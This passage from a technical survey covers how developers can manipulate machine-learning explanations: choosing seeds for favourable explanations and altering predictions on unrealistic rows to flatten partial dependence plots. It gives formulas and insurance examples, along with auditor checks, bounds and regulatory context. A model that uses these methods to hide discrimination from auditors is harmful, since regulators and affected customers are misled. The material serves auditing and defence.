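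Some explanations also vary less than others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divided saliency maps into regions and compared how networks ranked them. The resulting correlations were stable across seeds for two image classifiers, although individual maps can vary. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) found that boosted trees trained to recognise tumours produced the same explanation across seeds. Attributions from most deep networks also agreed with each other, but those from a minority had the opposite direction.

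One possible reason is that Bensmail explained the network's score for one class, while the prediction depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose s measures the evidence for a tumour. One network could score "tumour" as s and "no tumour" as −s, while another scores them as −s and −3s. The difference is 2s in both networks, so their predictions are identical, even though the tumour score rises with s in the first and falls in the second.

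### Telling manipulation from ordinary variation

An auditor who finds a surprising explanation needs to know whether training without manipulation could have produced it. A different random seed could easily move a sensitive feature from fifth to eighth in an importance ranking, but it is unlikely to produce a saliency map that highlights only the frame of every image.

An auditor can compare a model's PDP with those of other models trained on the same data, but has to choose the right measure of spread. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) averaged the PDPs of models whose errors were within 5% of the best model's, and drew a 95% confidence interval around the average. These models differed in type as well as seed. In 15 of 29 datasets, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the interval.

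The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual models. With 13 models, a typical one would fall inside it only about 40% of the time. On one dataset with that many models, the figure for the best model was 42%. An auditor who treated every curve outside such an interval as suspicious would accuse many honest developers.

Caraker and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. They train at least five models, divide the average gap between two features' scores by its standard error, and treat the order as stable if the result exceeds 1.96. With enough models, even a small gap passes. By their formula, a pair that barely passes with 25 models would be in the opposite order in 35% of individual models.

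Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a check called AXE that needs no retraining. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest and tests how well they predict the model's decisions, using only similar rows of real data. They tested it on switching models like those of Slack and colleagues, which hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the true sensitive feature above the decoy. In one COMPAS test, race predicted 99% of the decisions and the decoy predicted 74%.

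These were easy cases, because the biased rule used only the sensitive feature. AXE also cannot distinguish models that differ only in ways the real data do not reveal. In the linear example, x1 and x2 predict both models' outputs equally well, so AXE gives an explanation that names x1 the same score as one that names x2. It can detect a decoy that predicts the decisions badly, but not a developer's choice between the two models.

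### Choosing a convenient seed

A developer can exploit this variation without tampering with the model or the explanation method. They train the same network with many seeds, compute an unaltered explanation of each, and keep the accurate model whose explanation they like best. If one seed in ten gives the ranking they want, they need ten attempts on average, and 22 attempts give them a 90% chance of success. On a small tabular dataset, that many training runs take little computing time.

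Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, studied a broader version in which the analyst can also vary the model type, settings and data preparation. They started from a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets and looked for a more accurate model in which the forest's top feature was not among the top three. An hour of ordinary automated model selection found no such model for about a third of the datasets, while for a similar share almost every more accurate model met this condition.

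A search that optimised accuracy and the explanation together found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the datasets, 14 of them within six minutes. On heart-disease data, the same approach found some models that were more accurate than the forest and reversed the apparent effect of height.

Sharma and colleagues found in simulations that a feature's importance was easy to change when other features contained the same information, as in the linear example. Changing only the seed gives a developer fewer options than changing the whole procedure, but it is easier to defend because no seed is more correct than another, whereas a reviewer can ask why the developer chose an unusual model.

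Publishing the code, data and seed does not reveal whether a developer chose the seed for its explanation, because anyone who reruns the program will get the same model and explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer train many alternative models and see where the reported explanation falls among them. If the reviewer flags anything in the most favourable 5%, a developer who tried 20 seeds and kept the most favourable would be caught about 64% of the time, while an honest developer would be flagged 5% of the time. But if the developer only needs one feature to rank above another, and 40% of seeds produce that order, the chosen model will look ordinary.

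## Flattening a partial dependence plot by changing the model away from real data

A developer can also distort a partial dependence plot (PDP) without changing the reference data, by altering the model only where there are no real data. For example, some of the rows used to plot the effect of a driver's age describe a 20-year-old with 40 years of driving experience. No such customer exists, so the developer can change the prediction for those rows without changing what any customer pays.

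Apley's regression tree showed that predictions for such rows can be unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) reports the same problem in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models, whose slopes are the same everywhere.

Xin, Hooker and Huang turned this weakness into an attack in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), published in *Insurance: Mathematics and Economics* in 2025 as *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability*. Their main example is car insurance, where US regulators already expect to see partial dependence plots.

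### Calculating the compensating output

The altered model a combines the original model f with a classifier c and a second function g:

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) · f(x) + c(x) · g(x).

The classifier returns 0 for a realistic row, which gets the original prediction, and 1 for a row in the extrapolation region, which gets the output of g. Slack and colleagues' switching model has the same structure, but its second rule was just a harmless one, while Xin and colleagues calculate g's output to give the PDP a chosen shape.

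Suppose the software has set the plotted feature to z in every row. Let λ be the share of rows that the classifier flags as unrealistic, ρ the average original prediction for the remaining rows, and γ the single output that g gives to all the flagged rows. The height of the PDP at z is then

PD(z) = (1 − λ)ρ + λγ.

Setting this equal to the target height T and solving for γ gives

γ = (T − (1 − λ)ρ) / λ.

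The developer repeats the calculation for each value of z on the plot. The calculation needs no gradients, so it works for any type of model.

For example, let ρ be 0.20 and the target 0.14. If the classifier flags 40% of the rows, γ is (0.14 − 0.6 × 0.20)/0.4 = 0.05. If it flags only 10%, γ is (0.14 − 0.9 × 0.20)/0.1 = −0.4, which is not a valid probability. The attacker has to flag at least 30% of the rows to keep γ from going below zero. Raising a low curve takes fewer rows. To lift it from 0.10 to 0.14, the attacker has to flag only about 4.4% of them to keep γ from exceeding 1. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can produce impossible values.

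A small λ also makes the result less accurate on new data. Suppose an auditor's rows are slightly more realistic, so the classifier flags 2 percentage points fewer of them than the developer expected. The curve then rises from 0.140 to 0.143 with λ = 0.4, but to 0.152 with λ = 0.1, even if the model is allowed to output −0.4.

Xin and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, which they made by drawing each feature's value separately from the data. They made 30 to 100 times as many synthetic rows as real ones. Because every value was genuine, the classifier could not rely on oddities such as fractional ages and had to learn which combinations were unusual. They did not train it on the PDP's own rows, because many of those are realistic. Changing a customer's age from 40 to 41, for instance, usually produces a plausible customer.

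Unlike the attack on the reference data, this attack works even if the auditor inspects the data and collects a fresh sample. The manipulation is in the model, so a plot made from the new sample will also be misleading.

### Flattening several plots at once

To see what happens to the other plots, suppose an insurer has three customers, aged 20, 40 and 60, who have held their licences for 1, 20 and 40 years. Its model uses only age and predicts 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 claims a year. The insurer wants the PDP for age to be flat at 0.15. At each age, two of the three rows are unrealistic, so λ is 2/3, and the formula gives γ = 0.125 at age 20, 0.15 at age 40 and 0.175 at age 60. Bold figures in the table are predictions for real customers.

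| Age | Licensed 1 year | Licensed 20 years | Licensed 40 years | PDP for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **0.20** | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.15 | **0.15** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.175 | 0.175 | **0.10** | 0.15 |
| PDP for years licensed | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.125 | |

The age curve is now flat, and no customer's prediction has changed. But the curve for years licensed, which used to be flat, now falls from 0.175 to 0.125. Half of the effect has moved to the correlated feature. The insurer can flatten both curves by choosing the six unrealistic predictions differently.

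| Age | Licensed 1 year | Licensed 20 years | Licensed 40 years | PDP for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.10** | 0.15 |
| PDP for years licensed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | |

Xin and colleagues calculate γ separately for each feature whose plot they want to change, instead of solving for all the cells together. They then train a second classifier to recognise which feature the software has overwritten. If this classifier labels a row as having an overwritten age, the row gets the output calculated for age. If it labels the row as unaltered, the row gets the original prediction.

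With only two features, the second classifier would have to guess. A 20-year-old with 40 years of experience could be the oldest customer with a false age or the youngest with a false experience value. Real data have other features that help, such as a large no-claims discount, which would suggest that the age is probably the false value. When the classifier guesses wrong, the row gets an output meant for another plot, and both curves slightly miss their targets. These mistakes don't alter any more real predictions, because the second classifier only affects rows that the first passes to it.

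### The insurance, COMPAS and simulated experiments

Xin and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. The first came from a French insurance pricing competition and contained 99,918 records. Their model predicted the number of claims from 14 features, including the driver's age and how long the driver had held a licence. The second, COMPAS, covered about 5,850 defendants, and the model predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The third was artificial.

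| Data | Original model | Features attacked | Strongest correlation with the first feature | Target curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Boosted trees | Driver's age, vehicle value | 0.92 | Both flat |
| COMPAS | Neural network | Age, race | −0.58 | Both flat |
| Simulated | Neural network | x1, x6 | 0.3 | Flat for x1, slope of 2 for x6 |

Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you* reports that the original curve for age in the insurance data rose from about 0.140 to 0.160 claims. After the attack, it was nearly flat at around 0.142. If ρ was also 0.160 for the oldest drivers, the attacker needed to flag only about 11% of the rows there to keep γ from going negative. In the COMPAS data, the original curves showed lower predicted risk for older people and for Asian and Native American defendants, and the attack flattened both curves.

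The classifier sometimes mistakes a real person for a synthetic row, and that person then gets the compensating output. To measure this, Xin and colleagues counted the share of test rows that kept their original prediction. They scored the plot as

1 − (distance from the new curve to the target) / (distance from the original curve to the target),

so a curve that ends up a tenth as far from the target as it started scores 0.9.

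They then varied the confidence the classifier needed to flag a row from 5% to 95%. Lowering this threshold flagged more rows, which generally brought the curve closer to its target but changed more real predictions. The insurance curve for age was a partial exception, which they attribute to age having little influence on that model. The original curve was already close to flat, so even small errors worsened its score considerably.

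Xin and colleagues used the simulated data to test whether the attack needs strong correlations. The outcome was the sum of x1 to x5 plus noise, x6 had no effect, and every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3. They still roughly flattened the curve for x1 and made the curve for x6 rise, while leaving 92.09% of the predictions unchanged. Both curves bent somewhat near the middle, where the second classifier made many mistakes.

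Weak correlations are enough because their effects add up. When x1 is 2, it is two standard deviations above its average, but 2.4 above the value expected if x2 is −1, and 3.0 above the value expected if all five other features are −1. When x1 is close to its average, the row looks plausible whatever the other features are, which explains the difficulty near the middle of the plot.

The attack kept 92% of the predictions, so about one real row in 13 got a different one. Huang, in *When algorithms set your premium*, writes that the attack leaves actual pricing "entirely unchanged", which is true of the three-customer example but not of the experiments. The share of unchanged predictions also doesn't show how large the changes were. In the earlier example with γ = 0.05, a misclassified person whose original prediction was 0.20 would get 0.05, a quarter of the original.

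The attack also changed permutation importance, which measures how much a model's errors grow after shuffling one feature's values. On the simulated data, x6 gained importance and x1 lost some relative to the other features, as the developer would want. The scores also varied more from one shuffle to the next, because some compensating outputs were extreme.

### What ICE curves reveal

Xin and colleagues' first remedy is to draw the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves along with their average. As age changes along one customer's curve, the row eventually becomes unrealistic, and the prediction jumps from the original model's value to γ. Every flagged row has the same γ at a given age, so many curves jump onto the same line. In the COMPAS example, the ICE curves made the attack visible.

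This works only if the auditor sees all the curves. Software often saves space by showing just the 10th and 90th percentiles, and in the COMPAS example these revealed much less. If the altered predictions are lower than the rest and make up less than 10% of the rows, they fall below the 10th percentile and don't appear on the plot. If they make up more, the 10th percentile curve follows their shared line, which looks like ordinary variation between people.

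Marking each curve at the customer's actual age also helps. Goldstein and colleagues used such marks to find extrapolation in a neural network that rated 5,000 white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell and then rose as acidity decreased, but no actual wines lay on the rising part. On a manipulated insurance model, nearly all the marks would sit on the original predictions, so they alone would show younger and older customers getting different prices.

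The attacker can make the jumps harder to see. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is naive in this respect. Instead of giving all the flagged rows the same output, the developer could add an equal amount to each of their original predictions. The amount needed is

(T − original height of the PDP) / λ,

or −0.15 for an original height of 0.20, a target of 0.14 and λ = 0.4. The curves would then keep their natural spread, and a gradual transition would remove the sudden jumps.

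However, the attacker cannot flatten every ICE curve and still use age to set prices. If a customer's curve is flat, changing that customer's age never changes the prediction, so if all the curves are flat, any difference in predictions between young and old customers must come from other features.

ICE curves can differ in shape even when nobody has manipulated the model, so the difference does not prove fraud. In one such case, Goldstein and colleagues modelled the results of a depression trial with 156 patients. The PDP for the type of treatment was flat, but the ICE curves showed that changing the treatment could move a patient's predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction. The model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from medication for unmarried ones.

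Goldstein and colleagues also propose a test for whether such a pattern could have arisen by chance. The analyst generates 19 datasets in which the feature does not interact with the others, trains a model on each, and hides the real ICE plot among the plots from these 19 models. If a viewer picks out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction at the 5% significance level. The depression plot stood out clearly. But the test detects interactions equally well whether or not someone introduced them to mislead.

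### Correlations, additive models and real groups

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, warn that dependent features can lead analysts to wrong conclusions. Xin and colleagues therefore recommend checking for dependence before drawing a PDP, for example with a table of correlations. An analyst would see at once from such a table that the insurer's age and licence columns are correlated, but would find much less cause for concern in the simulated data, where no correlation exceeded 0.3.

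The table can also miss dependence entirely. Suppose three features are each 1 or −1, the first two are independent coin flips, and the third is always their product. Every pairwise correlation is zero, yet half of the eight combinations of values never occur. A developer could change the third feature's PDP by altering the model's predictions for half of the rows averaged at each value, without changing any real person's prediction. A high correlation shows only that the developer had an opportunity to manipulate the plot, and that opportunity exists in most real datasets.

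A third check is to fit a generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one curve per feature, to the black box's predictions and compare its curves with the PDPs. In the second insurance table, both PDPs are flat at 0.15, so a GAM with those curves would predict 0.15 for everyone. The black box's predictions actually range from 0.10 to 0.20, so the plots are missing something. But a model that hasn't been manipulated can produce the same mismatch if it has strong interactions between features.

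The GAM may also fail to show which feature is responsible. It could match all three customers' predictions using years licensed alone, with a flat curve for age that agrees with the manipulated plot in the first table. The problem is less severe when the correlation is 0.92 instead of perfect, but the GAM's split of the effect between age and years licensed would still be uncertain.

Xin and colleagues prefer that developers use a linear model or a GAM from the start where these are accurate enough. In an additive model, each feature's PDP has the same shape as the curve the model uses for that feature, so the developer cannot change the plot by changing predictions only for unrealistic customers. This prevents the attack but not discrimination through a substitute feature. The insurer could replace age with years licensed, charge its three customers the same prices as before, and truthfully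 report that age has no effect.

They also suggest using a black box only to discover useful features, which the developer then puts into a simpler model. A feature found this way could be a proxy for age, and a plot of its effect would not show that.

Huang and Hooker, in a 2026 article for the Wharton School, recommend examining the model's actual outputs for groups of real customers, such as age bands. The attack leaves most of these outputs unchanged, so the difference between young and old customers would remain visible, but the comparison would not show how much of it comes from age and how much from experience. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are meant to separate the two using only nearby values, so they require few queries in the altered region. Xin and colleagues list them as an alternative.

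### Putting the plot into the training loss

All of this assumes that the auditor cannot read the code, where two extra classifiers would look suspicious. A developer with a neural network can avoid them. The PDP is an average of predictions, so its gradient with respect to a weight w is an average of ordinary weight gradients:

∂PD(z)/∂w = (1/N) · Σ ∂f(row i with the plotted feature set to z)/∂w.

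The developer can therefore fine-tune the network as Heo and colleagues did, using the average squared gap between the PDP and its target as the attack loss. This requires only first derivatives, as did the attack on the reference data.

Training with this loss can find the extrapolation region without a classifier. Suppose the model's weights are the nine predictions in the insurer's table. For a 20-year-old, all three predictions start at 0.20. The PDP term pushes them down equally, but the prediction loss pulls the real customer's value back up. Gradient descent ends at 0.20, 0.125 and 0.125, as in the first table. In a real network, predictions for different rows depend on shared weights, so changing those for unrealistic rows can also affect real customers.

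Xin and colleagues mention a related option, retraining the original model on the flagged rows with γ as the correct answer, but note that it gives less precise control over the predictions and the plot.

In July 2026, *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, by Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, used this kind of loss for a constructive purpose. A scientist may know the general shape of a relationship but have few measurements. The scientist supplies a formula h, such as a · ln(age) + b for the strength of concrete, and the software minimises

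(1 − μ) · prediction loss + μ · average of (PD(z) − h(z))²,

with μ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the scientist does not know a and b, the software first estimates them from the raw outcomes. It then trains the network, pausing every 50 passes through the data to adjust a and b to the network's current PDP.

Claes and colleagues applied the constraint either at the feature values in the training data or at evenly spaced values across the feature's range. Even spacing generally worked better because it also constrained the network where data were scarce. In one artificial problem with correlated features, networks trained on 50 rows with the constraint at observed values were about as accurate as unconstrained networks trained on 300, and those with the constraint at evenly spaced values were much more accurate.

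The networks trained on 25, 50 or 100 of the 1,030 concrete samples. The constraint reduced errors, most of all with the smallest training sets. When the training data included only concrete up to 15 days old, unconstrained networks made poor predictions for older concrete. The evenly spaced constraint brought the errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. The results were similar when the team predicted the acidity of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity.

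The constraint can also help when the formula is wrong. With a square root instead of the logarithm, the concrete networks were no better than unconstrained ones under normal conditions, but they still did much better on concrete older than 15 days. The main drawback is computing time, because each point on the PDP requires a prediction for every row. Using a random sample of rows would be faster but less precise.

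The group's earlier *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems* (2023) kept the formula separate from the network. It fitted the formula to a trained model's PDP and trained a second model on the residuals. This worked better than the new method when the effects were additive, and worse when they were multiplicative.

The scientist's formula describes a real relationship, so a network can match it and also make better predictions. If a developer sets a flat target for a feature that affects the outcome, the two parts of the loss conflict. The network can resolve this conflict by changing its predictions for unrealistic rows or by relying on correlated features. Claes and colleagues suggest that their constraint encourages a network to use the plotted feature instead of features correlated with it. By the same reasoning, a flat target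 for age would encourage the network to use years licensed instead of age.

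## How far a feature-effect plot can move

The attacks on partial dependence plots (PDPs) show how far particular searches moved a curve, but a weak search can make a curve look safer than it is. A mathematical bound caps how far any attack of a given size can move the curve. In 2024, Baniecki and colleagues derived such bounds for PDPs, accumulated local effects (ALE) plots and an older type of curve called the conditional plot.

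### Changes to the data behind a PDP

The bound measures a change in the data by its total variation distance. For two distributions with densities p and p′, this is

d(p, p′) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − p′(x)| dx.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two datasets of the same size, it is the smallest share of rows that somebody would have to replace to turn one into the other.

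Suppose the model's predictions always lie between −B and B. Let p be the original density of all the features except the plotted one, and p′ the altered density. The PDP at z is the average of f(z, x) over these features, so

|PD(z) − PD′(z)| = |∫ f(z, x) · (p(x) − p′(x)) dx|
≤ ∫ |f(z, x)| · |p(x) − p′(x)| dx
≤ B · ∫ |p(x) − p′(x)| dx = 2B · d(p, p′).

The second line stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and the third replaces every prediction with the largest possible one.

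The earlier example with the model x1·x2·x3 reaches this bound. The attacker reversed the x3 column, which changed two of the three rows, so the distance is 2/3. The PDP at x1 = 1 fell from 2/3 to −2/3, a change of 4/3. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, B is 1 and the bound is also 4/3.

The bound is tighter when the model's predictions are probabilities. Subtracting ½ from every prediction lowers both curves equally, without changing the gap between them, and puts the predictions between −½ and ½. B is then ½, so the curve can move by at most d. An attacker who can replace only 5% of the rows can move any point on the curve by at most 5 percentage points.

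### The XOR example

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the bound with what they call the XOR function, a model that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive x1, the PDP equals the probability that x2 is positive. If x2 is uniformly distributed between a and b, where a < 0 and b > 0, this probability is b/(b − a). For negative x1, the PDP is −a/(b − a). The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign, which would make the probability negative.

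| Range of x2 | PDP for negative x1 | PDP for positive x1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both densities are 0.5 within their ranges. They differ only between −1 and −0.5 and between 1 and 1.5. Each interval adds 0.25 to the integral, so the distance is half of 0.5, or 0.25. With B = 1, the published bound allows the PDP at x1 = 1 to move by 0.5, twice the actual change. The tighter bound for probabilities allows 0.25, which equals the actual change.

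Manipulation can change the difference in height between two points on the curve by more than it moves either point. In this example, one side fell as the other rose, which turned a flat line into a step of 0.5.

A PDP of probabilities also has to stay between 0 and 1, so a point at 0.5 cannot move by more than 0.5. The published bound reaches 0.5 at a distance of only 0.25, so an auditor learns nothing more from it at larger distances.

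### Conditional plots and ALE

A conditional plot averages predictions only over rows whose feature value is already close to z. This avoids unrealistic rows but mixes the effects of correlated features. The insurer's original model used only age, yet its conditional plot for years licensed would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, because the more experienced customers were older.

The same proof applies to conditional plots, but the distance compares only the rows near z. An attacker can concentrate the changes there. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rows are near z and the attacker alters 10 of them. The distance is 0.01 for the whole dataset but 0.2 near z, so a plotted probability can move by at most 1 percentage point on the PDP and 20 on the conditional plot.

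ALE adds up slopes, so its bound requires a limit on how steep the model can be. A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the input by a distance t never changes the prediction by more than L·t. No slope can then exceed L. Repeating the proof with slopes instead of predictions shows that the average slope at each value changes by at most 2L times the distance there. The curve adds up these slopes from the left edge of the plot, x_min, and the possible changes add up with them:

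|ALE(z) − ALE′(z)| ≤ 2L · (z − x_min) · D,

where D is the largest distance at any value of the feature. With L = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the limit is 0.04 one unit from the edge and 0.4 ten units from it.

This growth depends partly on where the curve starts. If the software fixed the curve at its middle, the bound would grow in both directions. But ALE also isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, as a PDP is. Consider a model that outputs x1 − x2, limited to between 0 and 1, and data in which x2 is always x1 − 0.5. Every prediction on this data is 0.5, but a small increase in x1 alone raises the prediction by an equal amount, so the ALE curve rises by 10 over a range of 10. Baniecki and colleagues remark that a feature effect stays within the range of the predictions, which is true of PDPs and conditional plots but not of ALE.

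The Lipschitz condition also excludes decision trees, whose predictions jump. The PDP bound still covers them because it only requires predictions to be bounded.

Even when nobody has altered the data, ALE depends more than a PDP on which rows are sampled. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that a PDP's sampling error depends on the total number of rows, while ALE's depends on the number in each bin. In one test, they repeatedly drew fresh data and plotted x4 from Friedman's formula, a feature whose true effect rises by 10. With 250 rows and an overfitted boosted-tree model, the PDP curve typically varied by 0.12 and the ALE curve, which had only two or three rows per bin, by 1.96. With a well-tuned model, the figures were 0.02 and 0.26.

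### Changes to the model

If the data stay the same and the model changes from f to f′, the PDP moves by at most the largest difference between f and f′ on any input. A conditional plot moves by at most the largest difference on realistic inputs.

Baniecki and colleagues took both results from *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023), which covers methods such as SHAP and LIME that score features by removing them. When SHAP removes all features but one, its average prediction is the remaining feature's PDP, or its conditional plot if the software fills in the removed features using only rows that match that feature's value.

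Each SHAP score is an average of differences between two such predictions. If a change to the model moves each prediction by at most m, each score moves by at most 2m. The vector of all d scores then moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 2m√d, which is 0.06 for nine features and m = 0.01.

For ALE, the limit is (z − x_min) times the largest difference between the two models' slopes on realistic inputs. An ALE plot can still be manipulated, because two models can agree on all real data and have different slopes. The bank in Anders and colleagues' example added 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to its score, which is zero for every applicant. If income is unrelated to gender, the curves for income change as follows.

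| Curve for income | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| ALE | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Conditional plot | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ALE uses only applicants with nearby incomes, but it raises each one's income without raising their taxes, which moves the row away from the real data. Narrower bins don't help because the slope is the same however small the step. ALE avoids the extreme combinations that made the insurance attack possible, but it doesn't protect against every change made away from real data.

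Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast for SHAP. They compared two logistic regressions on data in which x1 and x2 were identical. One model used x1 and ignored x2, and the other did the reverse. Both models had nearly the same SHAP scores when the software filled in missing features conditionally, but the scores could differ widely when it didn't. The drawback of conditional filling is that it splits credit equally between x1 and x2, although each model uses only one of them.

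### Tests with altered data

Baniecki and colleagues compared the bounds with the changes that their genetic algorithm and random noise produced on the diabetes, credit and artificial data. For each neural network, they measured the curves at three values each of the most important feature, the least important feature and one in between.

On average, the PDPs moved less than the conditional plots. This fits the bounds, since fewer rows determine each point on a conditional plot. But the researchers had to approximate both the distances and the conditional distributions, and they warn that errors in these approximations may have affected the results. Where a curve moved less than its bound allowed, either the worst case was impossible for that model or the search failed to find it.

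### Randomised weights

An explanation should resist altered data but change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it does not depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find the network's mistakes. The paper compares such a map to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a model.

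Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, the rank correlation on ImageNet fell to zero almost immediately.

Baniecki and colleagues ran a version of this test on three-layer networks for six datasets, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to one layer after another. The PDPs and conditional plots changed, as they should. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less, even when the noise had damaged the network's accuracy. This is a weakness of ALE, because an auditor who saw only the ALE curve might not notice the damage.

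The paper calls this consistent with earlier findings that gradient-based attributions barely react to randomisation, but that summary is too broad because plain gradients passed the original test. On wine-quality data, Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between the original and randomised scores fell to about zero for removal-based methods but stayed near 0.5 for integrated gradients and gradient times input. ALE's reliance on slopes therefore doesn't fully explain its result.

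Part of the explanation may be that the test measures distances between curves. Noise can push a network's probabilities close to 0 or 1, where its slopes are small. If a PDP jumps from around 0.3 to 0.99 while an ALE curve that used to rise by 0.05 becomes flat, the ALE curve has moved much less, even though it has lost its entire shape. The noise also left part of the original network in place, since a weight of 2 would stay between 1 and 3 about 95% of the time.

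Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to relying on the randomization test alone. A map of pure random noise would pass it easily. If only the upper layers are randomized, any feature that the lower layers ignore should remain unimportant, so a correct map would keep some of its structure. The ALE result is a good reason to compare an ALE curve with other plots, but not enough to reject ALE.

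### What the bounds offer an auditor

To use the data bound, an auditor has to know how far the supplied data are from the original distribution. Calculating that distance requires knowing the original distribution, and an auditor who knows it can simply compute the original curve.

Estimating the distance from samples is also difficult. Two samples of continuous measurements rarely share a row, so the distance between the raw datasets is usually 1, even if both come from the same population. The auditor has to smooth the data first, and the estimate depends on the smoothing. The distance also grows as more columns change. Shifting one normally distributed column by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.04, while shifting ten independent ones by the same amount gives 0.13.

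The bounds for model changes have the same problem, because an auditor has no unmanipulated version of the model to compare it with. They are more useful to a developer who compresses a model and wants to know whether its explanations will stay similar, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often far too conservative.

The data bound is useful when something limits what the attacker can alter. If a hospital registry confirms that a dataset is complete and that 95% of its rows are genuine, a plotted probability can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points, however the other rows were changed. Completeness matters because an attacker can also mislead by choosing which genuine rows to supply.

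The bound also lets an auditor use a gap between two PDPs to estimate the minimum distance between the populations behind them. Suppose the PDP is at 0.5 on the developer's data but at 0.3 on a sample the auditor collected. With 1,000 rows in each, random sampling would rarely explain a gap of more than 0.05, so the distance between the two populations is probably at least 0.15. The difference could still have an innocent cause, such as data from another year.

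Statistical tests can put an upper limit on the distance without measuring it exactly. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies fairness measures rather than PDPs, but in a similar setting, where a company controls the sample that an auditor sees. It reports that combining several tests leaves less room for manipulation and that larger samples help most, although careful changes can still escape detection. A test that ruled out distances above 0.05 would limit the change in a plotted probability to 5 percentage points. It would have to compare whole rows, because the reversed x3 column would pass any test that checked each column separately.

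## What auditors can check, and what they cannot

US state regulators review the models that insurers use to price car and home insurance, and they coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) gives guidance on what to request when a model is built from decision trees. It recommends at least one PDP, ALE plot or Shapley plot for every variable and, for variables of concern, the insurer's commentary on why the relationship is reasonable. These plots are in the first of four levels of importance, which covers what a regulator needs to begin a review, although not every item is required for every filing.

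The appendix warns that PDPs assume the variables are independent. But the correlation matrix, which could show that they are not, is in level 3, for reviews where earlier answers left concerns unresolved. Level 2 includes evidence harder to fake, such as a comparison of predicted and observed averages for important variables. It also includes documentation complete enough to reproduce the rate for any hypothetical customer, which would let a regulator draw its own PDP. States can also ask the association for a technical review of a rate model, under a process described in a manual from NAIC (2025).

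California regulates how much each factor may matter in car insurance. Its Insurance Code, in FindLaw's text for January 2026, ranks the driver's safety record first, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience, then any optional factors. Section 2632.8 of the California Code of Regulations defines a factor's weight as

Σ |R_i − R| × E_i × B,

where R_i is the price multiplier for category i, R is the average multiplier, E_i is the category's share of the insured vehicles and B is the base rate. Suppose the base rate is $500, experienced drivers pay 0.9 times that and new drivers pay 1.4 times. If 20% of drivers are new, the average multiplier is 1 and the weight is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 500 = 80. If only 5% are new and the prices stay the same, the weight drops to about 24.

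The weight therefore depends on the reference data, as a PDP does. The regulation limits the insurer to three sources: all its currently insured vehicles, the data it used to develop the factors, or a dataset published by the state. The California Department of Insurance's *Information Related to Class Plan Development* page offers a representative sample of 10,000 records for this purpose. If the weights are in the wrong order, the insurer has to change the multipliers, which changes the prices.

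Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a person significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify how to produce or check these explanations.

### What each level of access can expose

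An insurance regulator may be able to calculate thousands of prices, while a rejected loan applicant may have only one explanation. The table shows which checks are possible at each level of access, and each row assumes the access in the rows above it.

| The auditor has | Can expose | Can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | An explanation that contradicts the decision or the person's own details | Any false explanation that fits both |
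| Queries to the model | A sensitive feature that changes decisions; a plot made from altered data, if the auditor has other data | A different model used only for the audit; misleading predictions away from real data |
| The original data and recorded decisions | Altered or selectively chosen rows; scores assigned to the wrong people; unequal outcomes between groups | Misleading predictions away from real data |
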